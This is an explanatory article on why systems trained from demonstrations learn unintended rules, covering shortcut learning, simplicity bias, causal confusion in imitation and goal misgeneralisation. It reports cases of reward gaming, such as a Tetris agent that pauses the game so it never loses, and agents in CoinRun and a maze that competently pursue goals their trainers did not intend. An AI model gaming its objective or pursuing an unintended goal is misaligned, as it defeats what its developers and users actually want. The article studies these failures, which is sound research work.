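# Intended Meaning or Surface Correlation: What Deep Learning Systems Learn from Demonstrations

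## Why the same demonstrations fit several tasks

Learning from demonstrations is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which engineers record examples of a task done well and train a computer system to act the same way. It suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can describe, and both robots and language models learn partly by it. The intended task is what the people training the system want it to do, including in situations that the examples do not cover. A finite set of examples almost always fits other tasks equally well, a problem called underdetermination. A system can therefore reproduce every example perfectly and still have learned the wrong task.

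### How a system learns from examples

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs are close to a target. When the outputs are actions, the function is called a policy, and it maps what the system observes to what it does.

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. In imitation learning, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, the system copies an expert, which may be a person or a slower, more computationally demanding program. Large systems are usually trained in several stages, starting with pretraining on a huge, general body of text or images, followed by fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen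 examples. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from and how often each occurs. A situation that differs systematically from those is out of distribution.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives how firmly to grasp a wet cup as an example of what a demonstration captures and a written specification does not. In the survey's formula for behaviour cloning, the policy assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to the expert action *a* recorded in each situation *s*, and training lowers the average of −log π(*a* | *s*). The average reaches zero when the policy gives every demonstrated action a probability of one. The formula has no term for the expert's reason for acting. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says the method assumes that the expert acts optimally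 and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action in any given state.

Behaviour cloning has another well-known weakness, which is easy to confuse with underdetermination. Small errors add up and carry a robot into states that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this the covariate shift problem. Underdetermination is different because a robot that has learned an unintended rule may move smoothly and still pick up the wrong object.

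### Red blocks on the left

Suppose someone trains a robot arm with fifty demonstrations. In half of them, a red block lies on the left of the table, and the trainer guides the arm to pick it up. In the other half, a blue block lies on the right, and the arm leaves it alone. The trainer wants the robot to collect red blocks. The block's side is a surface cue because it goes along with the correct action in the examples but does not make that action correct.

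Colour and side together allow four combinations, and the robot has met two of them. For each of the other two there are two possible actions, which makes four rules that fit all fifty demonstrations:

| Rule: pick up the block if it is … | Red, left (shown) | Blue, right (shown) | Red, right (never shown) | Blue, left (never shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | pick up | leave | pick up | leave |
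| on the left | pick up | leave | leave | pick up |
| red and on the left | pick up | leave | leave | leave |
| red or on the left | pick up | leave | pick up | pick up |

All four rules bring the behaviour-cloning formula to exactly zero. Fifty thousand more demonstrations of the same two scenes would leave them tied.

The number of candidate rules grows very quickly with the number of correlated features. If *k* two-valued features always go together in the demonstrations, there are 2^*k* combinations, and the robot has seen two of them, so 2^(2^*k* − 2) rules fit. If the red blocks are also the larger ones, four rules become 64. With five such features there are more than a billion, and a camera image has far more than five. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, make the general point that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training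 set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one training finds. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) sets only two tasks against each other in its experiments, but also allows that the real choice may be among an infinite family.

The usual test of a trained system, on examples held back at random, does not show which task it learned, because those examples come from the same source and also have red blocks on the left and blue ones on the right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors with about the same error on such a test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification based on how many ways of fitting the data give different predictions out of distribution.

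Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the effect with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so shape, position or the number of white pixels was enough to give the right answer. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to use position. People typically classify such pictures by shape without realizing they have made a choice.

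A change in the pairing of features exposed the network's reliance on a surface cue. A crossed test makes such a change deliberately, pairing the intended feature with the wrong surface cue to show which one the system follows. For the robot, that means testing both a red block on the right and a blue block on the left. Both are needed because a robot that picks up the red block on the right may be following either colour or the rule "red or on the left", and only the blue block on the left distinguishes the two.

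Adding crossed cases to the training set removes some of the ambiguity, but often not all of it. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) gives an example similar to the one with blocks. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and must then name a green circle. Colour suggests "dax" and shape suggests "fep". If the learner also sees a purple diamond labelled "fep" during training, it can infer a simple rule based on colour, because diamonds now carry both labels and colour alone sorts all the examples. But the extra example doesn't help a learner that goes by overall resemblance to past examples, because a purple diamond has no feature in common with a green circle. Dasgupta and colleagues built tests of this kind using points in a plane, text and images, and found that standard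 neural networks lean towards resemblance.

In the block demonstrations, the equivalent addition would be a blue block on the left that the arm leaves alone. This rules out "on the left" and "red or on the left", but not "red and on the left", and a robot with that rule would still ignore every red block on the right. A learner's choice among the remaining rules depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one rule over others that fit equally well.

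### A wrong signal and an ambiguous one

The example has an intended task (collect red blocks), a training signal (the fifty demonstrations) and a learned rule. Other systems use labels or rewards as the signal. When the learned rule differs from the intended task, it is important to know whether the problem lay in the signal.

Sometimes a system learns the wrong task because its training signal was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recall an algorithm that was supposed to play Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Pausing was a good way to meet the objective its designers had set, so the remedy is to correct the objective. The block demonstrations contain no such error. Each one shows the right action for the intended task, but that action is also right for three other tasks.

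Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a theorem about each situation. In their example, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose first that the engineer's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. Then every sufficiently capable system will end up predicting the engineer's verdict instead of the truth, because that scores best.

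If every label is instead correct, "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" score equally well. They give different answers only for code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same set of best policies in every training situation. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce a system with either objective.

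Unlike the first theorem, the second shows only what may happen. Real training methods favour some rules over others, sometimes strongly, so although the second theorem rules out a guarantee that the system learns the intended rule, only experiments can show how often it learns an unwanted one. The theorem does make better labels, a popular remedy, look weak. They correct a wrong signal, but when the labels are already perfect, resolving an ambiguous signal requires different situations or another source of information about what the trainer wanted.

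### Where the intention is

The recordings contain positions, colours and movements of the arm, but not the trainer's purpose. Bell and Wang observe that developers usually have a clear idea of what a system should produce but only a loose idea of how, and that writing down the intended function exactly is practically impossible. If developers could write it down, they would have little need for examples.

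The trainer may not have fully worked out the intended task either. Someone who wants red blocks may never have thought about an orange one, or about a red block that a child is holding. In such cases, the intended task can only mean what the trainer would want after thinking about it, and sometimes that has no definite answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* describes an older, philosophical version of the problem, which concerns emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations equally support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined after *t*.

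Goodman argued that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words are taken as basic. "Grue" needs one if "green" and "blue" are basic, but "green" needs one if "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" are. He therefore could not reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. His own solution was entrenchment, which favors "green" because people have made far more predictions with it than with "grue". W. V. Quine added an evolutionary reason, which Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Some properties strike people as natural, on this account, because noticing them helped their ancestors survive.

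Neither answer helps the robot much. A network has no such evolutionary past, though pretraining on human writing may give it some human habits of description. The larger difficulty is that "red" and "on the left" are both ordinary, well-entrenched properties. Goodman's solution rules out hypotheses built on strange properties, but the rival hypotheses that cause trouble in practice seldom rely on them.

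In Quine's best-known example, a linguist is learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might stand for a part of a rabbit's body, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or rabbithood. Pointing cannot settle the meaning, because anyone who points at a rabbit points at all of these. To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, the linguist would already need to know how the language expresses "the same".

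The two puzzles bear on training differently. Looking at a new emerald at time *t* settles the dispute over "grue", much as a crossed test settles the dispute over the blocks. Quine held that rival translations could fit everything a speaker would ever be disposed to say, so no observation would settle the dispute. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right. Someone who wants blocks moved doesn't need to settle this, since two rules that call for the same action in every possible situation are equally good. The rules to worry about are those that agree on all the examples and disagree later.

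### Cues that really do predict

Many surface cues are reliable. In ordinary photographs, for example, the texture of an animal's coat is an excellent guide to its species. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard image networks label an elephant. Buckner discusses experiments from 2019 in which networks were trained only on images with adversarial alterations, which people can barely see and which make networks give wrong labels. These networks still did well on ordinary new photographs. Evidently, photographs contain patterns that people do not perceive but that predict what the photographs show. Buckner leaves open whether these patterns are genuine properties of the objects or artefacts comparable to lens flare, which can also be useful for prediction.

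In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect fractures using 17,587 hip X-rays. It scored 0.78, which is the probability that it ranks a random fractured hip above a random unfractured one; guessing would score 0.5. A second model scored 0.89 without any X-rays, using only facts about the hospital's procedure, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had ordered the image as a priority.

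Badgeley and colleagues then assembled a test set in which patients with and without fractures had similar personal details and had been handled similarly by the hospital. On that set the X-ray network scored 0.52. It had been relying on the circumstances of the scan, which it detected from the pixels. A network can learn to detect the fractures themselves. Another group's detector, trained on other data, still scored 0.99 after similar matching, although fewer variables were available to match on in that case.

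Whether the priority mark is a superficial cue depends on the task. It carries real information, because doctors hurry when they suspect a break, so it is useful to a hospital manager who wants to forecast tomorrow's operations. But a doctor who wants a second opinion on the bone already knows about the mark. If a network that reads X-rays relies on it without the doctor's knowledge, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting with patPatients' details such as age and recent falls. A model that considered the image and the details together scored 0.86, while a simulated doctor who added the details to the network's finished verdict scored 0.84. This modest loss comes entirely from not knowing what the verdict is based on.

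A cue is superficial only relative to what the system is for. Bell and Wang found that researchers reason this way, mostly without admitting it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but only 4% of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed relied on that definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%), or was something a human would not use (18%). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". This goes a little too far, because once someone has chosen the system's purpose, whether a cue will stop matching the right action where the system is used is a question of fact.

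### Three things a system may have learned

A trained system that reproduces its demonstrations may have learned the intended rule. It may instead have learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on a surface cue and fails when that cue no longer matches the intended task, as when the robot reaches for whatever lies on the left. Or it may have learned something broader than anyone meant. Geirhos and colleagues describe image networks that classify an abstract pattern of curves and lines as a guitar with high confidence, and that put a vast range of other images in the same category, some of which look to people like white noise or food. They rightly call this generalisation in an unintended direction rather than a "failure to generalise".

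Shortcuts are the easier of the two errors to catch, because a crossed test can target a suspected cue directly. If the robot has instead learned to pick up anything in a warm colour, its rule fits all fifty demonstrations and passes both crossed tests, since it takes the red block on the right and leaves the blue one on the left. The mistake appears only when somebody puts an orange medicine bottle on the table, and a tester thinking about colour and side has no particular reason to do that.

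## Shortcuts and mistaken causes

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that give the right answers on both the training examples and held-out examples from the same source, but fail when the source changes. Rules that only memorise the training examples fail on the held-out ones, where developers can see the failure.

Many of the early cases came from image recognition. Some networks recognised cows by the grass around them and missed a cow on a beach. Others, like the hip-fracture network, relied on the circumstances of a scan. One judged pneumonia partly by which hospital an X-ray came from, and did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. Animals learn this way too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour. When the experimenters controlled for smell, they found that the rats had been relying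 on the odour of the paint.

### Why a network settles on the simple cue

Ordinary photographs contain too many cues for anyone to say exactly why a network relied on a particular one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images from two halves, a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to sort the images perfectly. They trained networks on 50,000 of these images and then scrambled one half at a time, so that it no longer had any relation to the label. The networks scored 0.5, equivalent to guessing, with scrambled digits and a perfect 1.0 with scrambled photographs, which shows that they had ignored the photographs entirely. The result is old and the images are artificial, but few experiments isolate the preference for a simpler cue so clearly.

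Shah and colleagues call the preference for simple features "simplicity bias". They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes. For a feature that is a single number, one cut is enough if positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, but it takes four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line.

The simpler feature can also be the less reliable one. Colour separates white swans from bears except when the bear is a polar bear, whereas shape would almost always work but is harder to compute. To test whether networks favour simplicity or reliability, Shah and colleagues made examples that each consisted of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number was enough to classify most examples, but added noise meant that the best possible rule using it was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers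 could classify every example correctly but required several thresholds. The networks relied on the noisy number alone, which made them less accurate than they could have been, even on new examples from the same source.

Shortcuts arise partly because networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and because training changes a network little once its errors are small. Under the −log π penalty used in behaviour cloning, choosing between two actions at random gives a penalty of 0.69. A rule that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 reduces the penalty to 0.01, so learning a second feature can barely reduce it further. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an effect in animal learning, in which an animal that already associates a flash of light with food may fail to learn that a new signal predicts food just as well.

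The strength of the bias outside the laboratory is still uncertain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the most extreme results come from partly artificial data, because nobody has a general definition of a feature. Their own definition and proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer. What counts as simple also depends on the network. The network that sorted stars from moons by position had a separate connection for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut.

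### The case for expecting the wrong rule

Underdetermination suggests a pessimistic argument about learning from examples:

1. Many rules fit the training examples equally well.
2. Training selects a rule only for how well it fits.
3. The intended rule is a tiny share of the rules that fit.
4. Training will therefore probably produce an unintended rule.

As the block demonstrations showed, many rules can fit the same examples. If five features always occurred together, a rule picked at random from the rules that fit would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being the intended one.

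Training must select for something besides fit, rather than drawing at random from the rules that fit the training images. Among the rules that label those images correctly, the ones that give arbitrary answers everywhere else vastly outnumber the sensible ones. Networks can represent these arbitrary rules, since, as Shah and colleagues note, a large network can even fit images with random labels. If only fit mattered, a trained network would therefore do no better than guessing on new images, but networks do well on new images from the same source.

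Engineers can change a policy's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalise beyond its demonstrations. In *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024) did this by rewriting the demonstrations to record where each object was relative to the robot's gripper instead of where it was in the room. In a further version, they recorded any object beyond a chosen distance as exactly that far away, because distant objects rarely affect what the gripper should do. Policies trained on the rewritten demonstrations coped better with some unfamiliar starting positions, both in three simulated tasks and in pushing an object with a real robot. The rewriting added no new behaviour, but it did add an assumption that fails if absolute position matters. For a task with a fixed target, the engineers sometimes had to add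 the target as an extra object.

Pretraining also changes the bias. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained image-and-text model that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It compares policies with no pretraining, with pretraining on robot data, and with pretraining on robot data plus images and text. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, they succeeded 97%, 96% and 97% of the time. On CALVIN, which tests policies in an environment absent from their training, they completed a chain of five tasks in 59%, 63% and 71% of attempts. Each benchmark has its own demonstrations, so the comparison does not follow a single policy from familiar scenes to unfamiliar ones, but it does show that policies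 with different pretraining can score about the same on an ordinary test and still perform differently elsewhere.

The claim that intended rules are a tiny share is true if every rule counts equally. Each new combination of features in the demonstrations only halves the number of rules that fit. Five features have 32 combinations, and a learner with no bias would have to see all of them before only one rule remained. But if the learner strongly favours rules that use one feature, only five candidates matter. One extra demonstration, in which the arm picks up a block that is red but has the other four features reversed, can then rule out the other four candidates.

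Diverse data therefore helps when it breaks the correlation that a network would otherwise use. A larger dataset does not necessarily do this. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts, because some of the correlations also hold in the real world, where cows, for example, spend most of their time on grass.

A narrower version of the pessimistic argument holds. If a surface cue is easier for a particular network to extract than the intended feature, and nothing in training separates the two, the network will probably learn the cue. Counting the possible rules cannot show how often this happens. A bias that works well in general also need not favour what people intend. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes how researchers have credited the same preference for simple functions with helping networks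 generalise and blamed it for their reliance on spurious cues. There is also reason to expect networks to learn shortcuts, because researchers have mostly kept the architectures and training methods that do well on ordinary held-out examples, and shortcuts do well on those too.

### When actions change what comes next

A robot's actions help determine what it observes next, so its mistakes can compound, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture.

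Suppose a classifier is wrong 1% of the time. Over 100 images it makes one mistake on average. Suppose a policy has the same 1% chance of error at every step, but its first error puts it in a situation no demonstration covered, and it never recovers. Over 100 steps it has a 63% chance of going wrong, and on average it spends about 37 steps off course. As long as errors are rare, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of steps off course, because the policy has twice as many chances to go wrong and, on average, twice as many steps left when it does. Robots often recover, so this is close to the worst case.

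A standard remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act, collects the expert's choice of action in the situations the learner reached, and adds those choices to the training data. This works for simple mistakes and also helps with causal confusion, a subtler problem in which an imitator treats a correlate or an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Drivers usually brake for more than an instant, so in the recordings the light predicts very well whether the driver is braking now. The network that receives the uncovered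 images learns to brake when the light is on.

Both networks predict the human's actions well. On the road, however, the dashboard light comes on only when the network itself brakes. While the light is off, the network that sees it does not brake, so the light stays off even when a pedestrian steps into the road. The network without the dashboard has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues treat worse driving with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

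The recordings show how often the driver brakes when the light is on, written P(brake | light on). A safe policy instead depends on how often the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand, written P(brake | do(light on)). The first probability is close to one, but the second is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking, because drivers do not brake in response to their own brake light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get quantities of the second kind right only if it knows which observations cause the expert's actions.

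They then looked for the effect in five simulated tasks: getting a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained networks with and without a record of the expert's previous action. In the games, the record was a small white number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks acted for themselves, those with the record needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the record predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

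De Haan and colleagues also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99) but drove worse. It scored 145 for distance driven, against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the other driving measures also favored the policy without the path. Nobody had planted a misleading cue in this case, and most engineers would think a driver needs the car's recent path.

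### How to find the cause

As with the blocks, more recordings of the same kind would not help. Someone has to intervene by changing the situation or asking the expert about new situations.

De Haan and colleagues assume that an observation consists of *n* separate factors, each of which may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2^*n* possible sets of causes. They train a single network to cover all of these sets by hiding a random selection of factors in each example and giving the network that selection as an extra input. After training, they can choose which factors to hide and obtain a policy that relies only on the rest.

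One way to choose is to run the policy with one selection of factors for an episode, record the total reward, and then try another selection. The program uses linear regression to estimate how much each factor helps, so it doesn't have to test all 2^*n* selections. On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the white number.

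The other way is to query the expert about situations where the candidate policies disagree most, and keep the selection that best predicts the answers. This took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. It did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreeing with the expert does not always mean a good score.

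Both methods rely on information that the original demonstrations lacked. A reward gives direct information about the intended task, and an expert who answers new questions provides new demonstrations. Both methods also need the factors to be separate. For the games, another network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and results on MountainCar worsened when the researchers deliberately mixed its factors together. The researchers also planted the misleading cue themselves, so these experiments show that the methods can work, but not that they would find an unsuspected cue in real traffic.

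Later remedies use other information. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the state in which an episode begins to find misleading observations and mask them. The method uses no rewards or expert queries, and it succeeded on two small control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look while they perform a task. Replacing demonstrations with human judgements does not remove the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The system misidentified the causes of those choices even with many comparisons.

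### Policies that repeat themselves

The most common misleading cue in imitation may be the expert's last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts this driver correctly at every moment except the one when the driver sets off, but if the policy has to drive, it stays stopped at the light.

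An imitator can learn to predict an expert's next action from its previous ones instead of responding to the current situation. "Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories" calls this the copycat problem and expects it when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can infer past actions from past observations. For example, two video frames are enough to tell whether a car was moving. To test for copying, the paper trained imitators on six simulated movement tasks and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For the simulated humanoid, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert. More predictable imitators tended to earn less reward, and some imitators of a running robot never started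 moving.

Many tasks require information about the past, so hiding it from the network isn't always a workable fix. Wen and colleagues instead trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped identify the next one.

Newer policies can rely too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test. Older policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, copied past actions too much. Diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise, depended on their past actions far less than the expert did. When Torne and colleagues made diffusion policies predict past actions as well as future ones, performance on tasks with long histories improved about threefold. How much a policy copies therefore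 depends on what kind of policy it is, and a remedy for copying could make a diffusion policy worse.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tried an even more direct way to make a policy remember. Their robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every episode, so it needed to know how many it had already pressed. They added a training target that required the network to report this count. The network became better at counting in new expert demonstrations. But in its own attempts, counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 55.5% to 19%.

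Mark and colleagues blame the narrow range of histories in the demonstrations. When an expert rarely misses a button, elapsed time, for example, might predict the number of presses as well as the presses themselves do. A robot that misses and tries again produces a history unlike any in the demonstrations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can't cover them all. They instead used a vision-language model to pick out the few frames that mattered, such as the moments when the robot pressed a button. On four real tasks, their method's success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

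### Carrying the intent into a new scene

These experiments add a cue or a history and check whether the imitator performs worse. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests more broadly whether an imitator still does what the demonstrator intended when the scene changes. In its flat, simulated world, a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks. The eight tasks include lining up all the blocks and grouping them by colour. The demonstrations for each task come from a single fixed scene, which the designers chose so that a person could infer the goal from a few of them. The tests then change one thing at a time, such as the positions, colours or shapes of the blocks.

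The networks learned each task from ten demonstrations. The table gives average scores, where 1 is a perfect performance and 0 is the score for doing nothing. The first row includes augmentation, which adds shifted, rotated or recoloured copies of the training images. In GAIL, a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner earns reward when the two are hard to distinguish.

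| Method | Demonstration scene | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Behaviour cloning, several tasks together | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

New layouts were the hardest change. In one task the robot drove nearly the same arc wherever it started and wherever the blocks were. Augmentation helped a little with small changes but hardly at all with new layouts. Training on several tasks together made the response to new colours worse, perhaps because the network had begun to use colour to identify the task. Diverse training data can create surface cues as well as remove them.

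Changing the viewpoint helped more on new layouts. Behaviour cloning scored 0.14 on them when the image was always centred on the robot, compared with 0.04 for a fixed overhead view. When the task was to drive to a coloured region, the robot-centred policies tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then move forward, which works wherever the region is.

These networks were small and trained on very few demonstrations, so the scores are weak evidence about current robots. A low score also does not show that a robot has learned a different goal, because a robot that repeats a memorised arc may lack the skill to do anything else. Toyer and colleagues mention that an imitator, whatever the size of its network, also cannot ask the demonstrator what an ambiguous demonstration meant.

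### Mistaken causes in large robot policies

Large pretrained policies can still memorise positions. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, to put a pen in a holder. Like most robot policies, it received the position of its own arm as well as camera images. All 300 demonstrations used a table 80 cm high. The robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height, but in none with the table at 72 cm or 90 cm.

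Zhao and colleagues then shifted the arm position that the policy received to match the change in the table's height. The robot succeeded 30 times out of 30 at both heights, which is strong evidence that it had been using the arm position as a shortcut. When they removed the arm position from the input, the robot succeeded 30 times out of 30 on the low table and 17 on the high one, and wide-angle cameras raised the 17 to 29. As with the brake light, the policy did better with less information. Arm position can still be useful in other settings. Removing it worked here because the cameras could supply what the task required and the policy output movements relative to the hand.

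Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, kept a later model, π0.5, fixed and trained a small module to correct its actions while it worked. Whenever a human operator took over, the module's training target was *h* − *b*, the difference between the operator's action *h* and the action *b* that π0.5 would have taken.

Giving the module *b* as an input provides the action it has to correct, but also lets it make its own prediction *g* of the operator's action and output *g* − *b*. Its error is then (*g* − *b*) − (*h* − *b*) = *g* − *h*, the same as for a policy that copies the operator from scratch. When the robot adds this correction to *b*, *b* cancels and the action is *g*. The large model then contributes nothing, and a small module trained on a handful of examples determines the whole action.

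In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, π0.5 alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Success rose to 95% with a module that received only the size of π0.5's planned movement, not *b*. With a module that did receive *b*, success fell to 40%, and in many failures the gripper hovered over the target making small movements until time ran out. Guo and colleagues call the confusion inevitable once the module has *b*. The algebra doesn't prove this, because a module could also use *b* to make a modest correction. The drop from 95% to 40% is better evidence that a module given *b* tends not to use it that way.

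Researchers disagree about how much these failures have in common. Guo and colleagues cite work that attributes the failures to covariate shift and rejects the label "causal confusion." They also observe that no remedy for one instance, except repeatedly querying the expert, has been shown to work for another. Meanwhile, use of the label has spread, and *CofactVLA* (2026), for instance, applies it to vision-language-action models that follow a familiar scene and ignore their instructions.

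*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a case closer to the brake light example. Three VLAs learned to pack a fast-food order from demonstrations that always began with two burgers on the table. The operator packed one burger and then the fries, so a single burger on the table was always an effect of having packed the first, and packing the fries always came next. When a test began with only one burger on the table, the policies skipped it and reached for the fries, although the instruction had not changed and they could pack a burger.

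## Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A trained system that does badly in a new situation may have lost its competence, or it may be competently pursuing a goal its trainers did not intend. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation when the reward or feedback used in training was correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent. (This Shah is not the one who studied simplicity bias.) The agent moves around a simulated 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a scripted partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

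When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collected one penalty after another, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following. But no partner had misled it during training, so the goals "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had led to much the same behaviour.

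### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The researchers modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

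They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. A commenter on an earlier account, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from the graph that moving the coin in 2% of levels cut the failure rate to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with a moved coin rose.

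Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. Their agent trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it had been collecting coins by accident. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which suggests it had learned a little about coins.

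In the maze experiment, a mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. This helped, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led them to the cheese.

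Another version of the maze tested whether the agent followed colour or shape. During training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was the wrong goal if the trainer wanted lines, but nothing in training showed which feature mattered.

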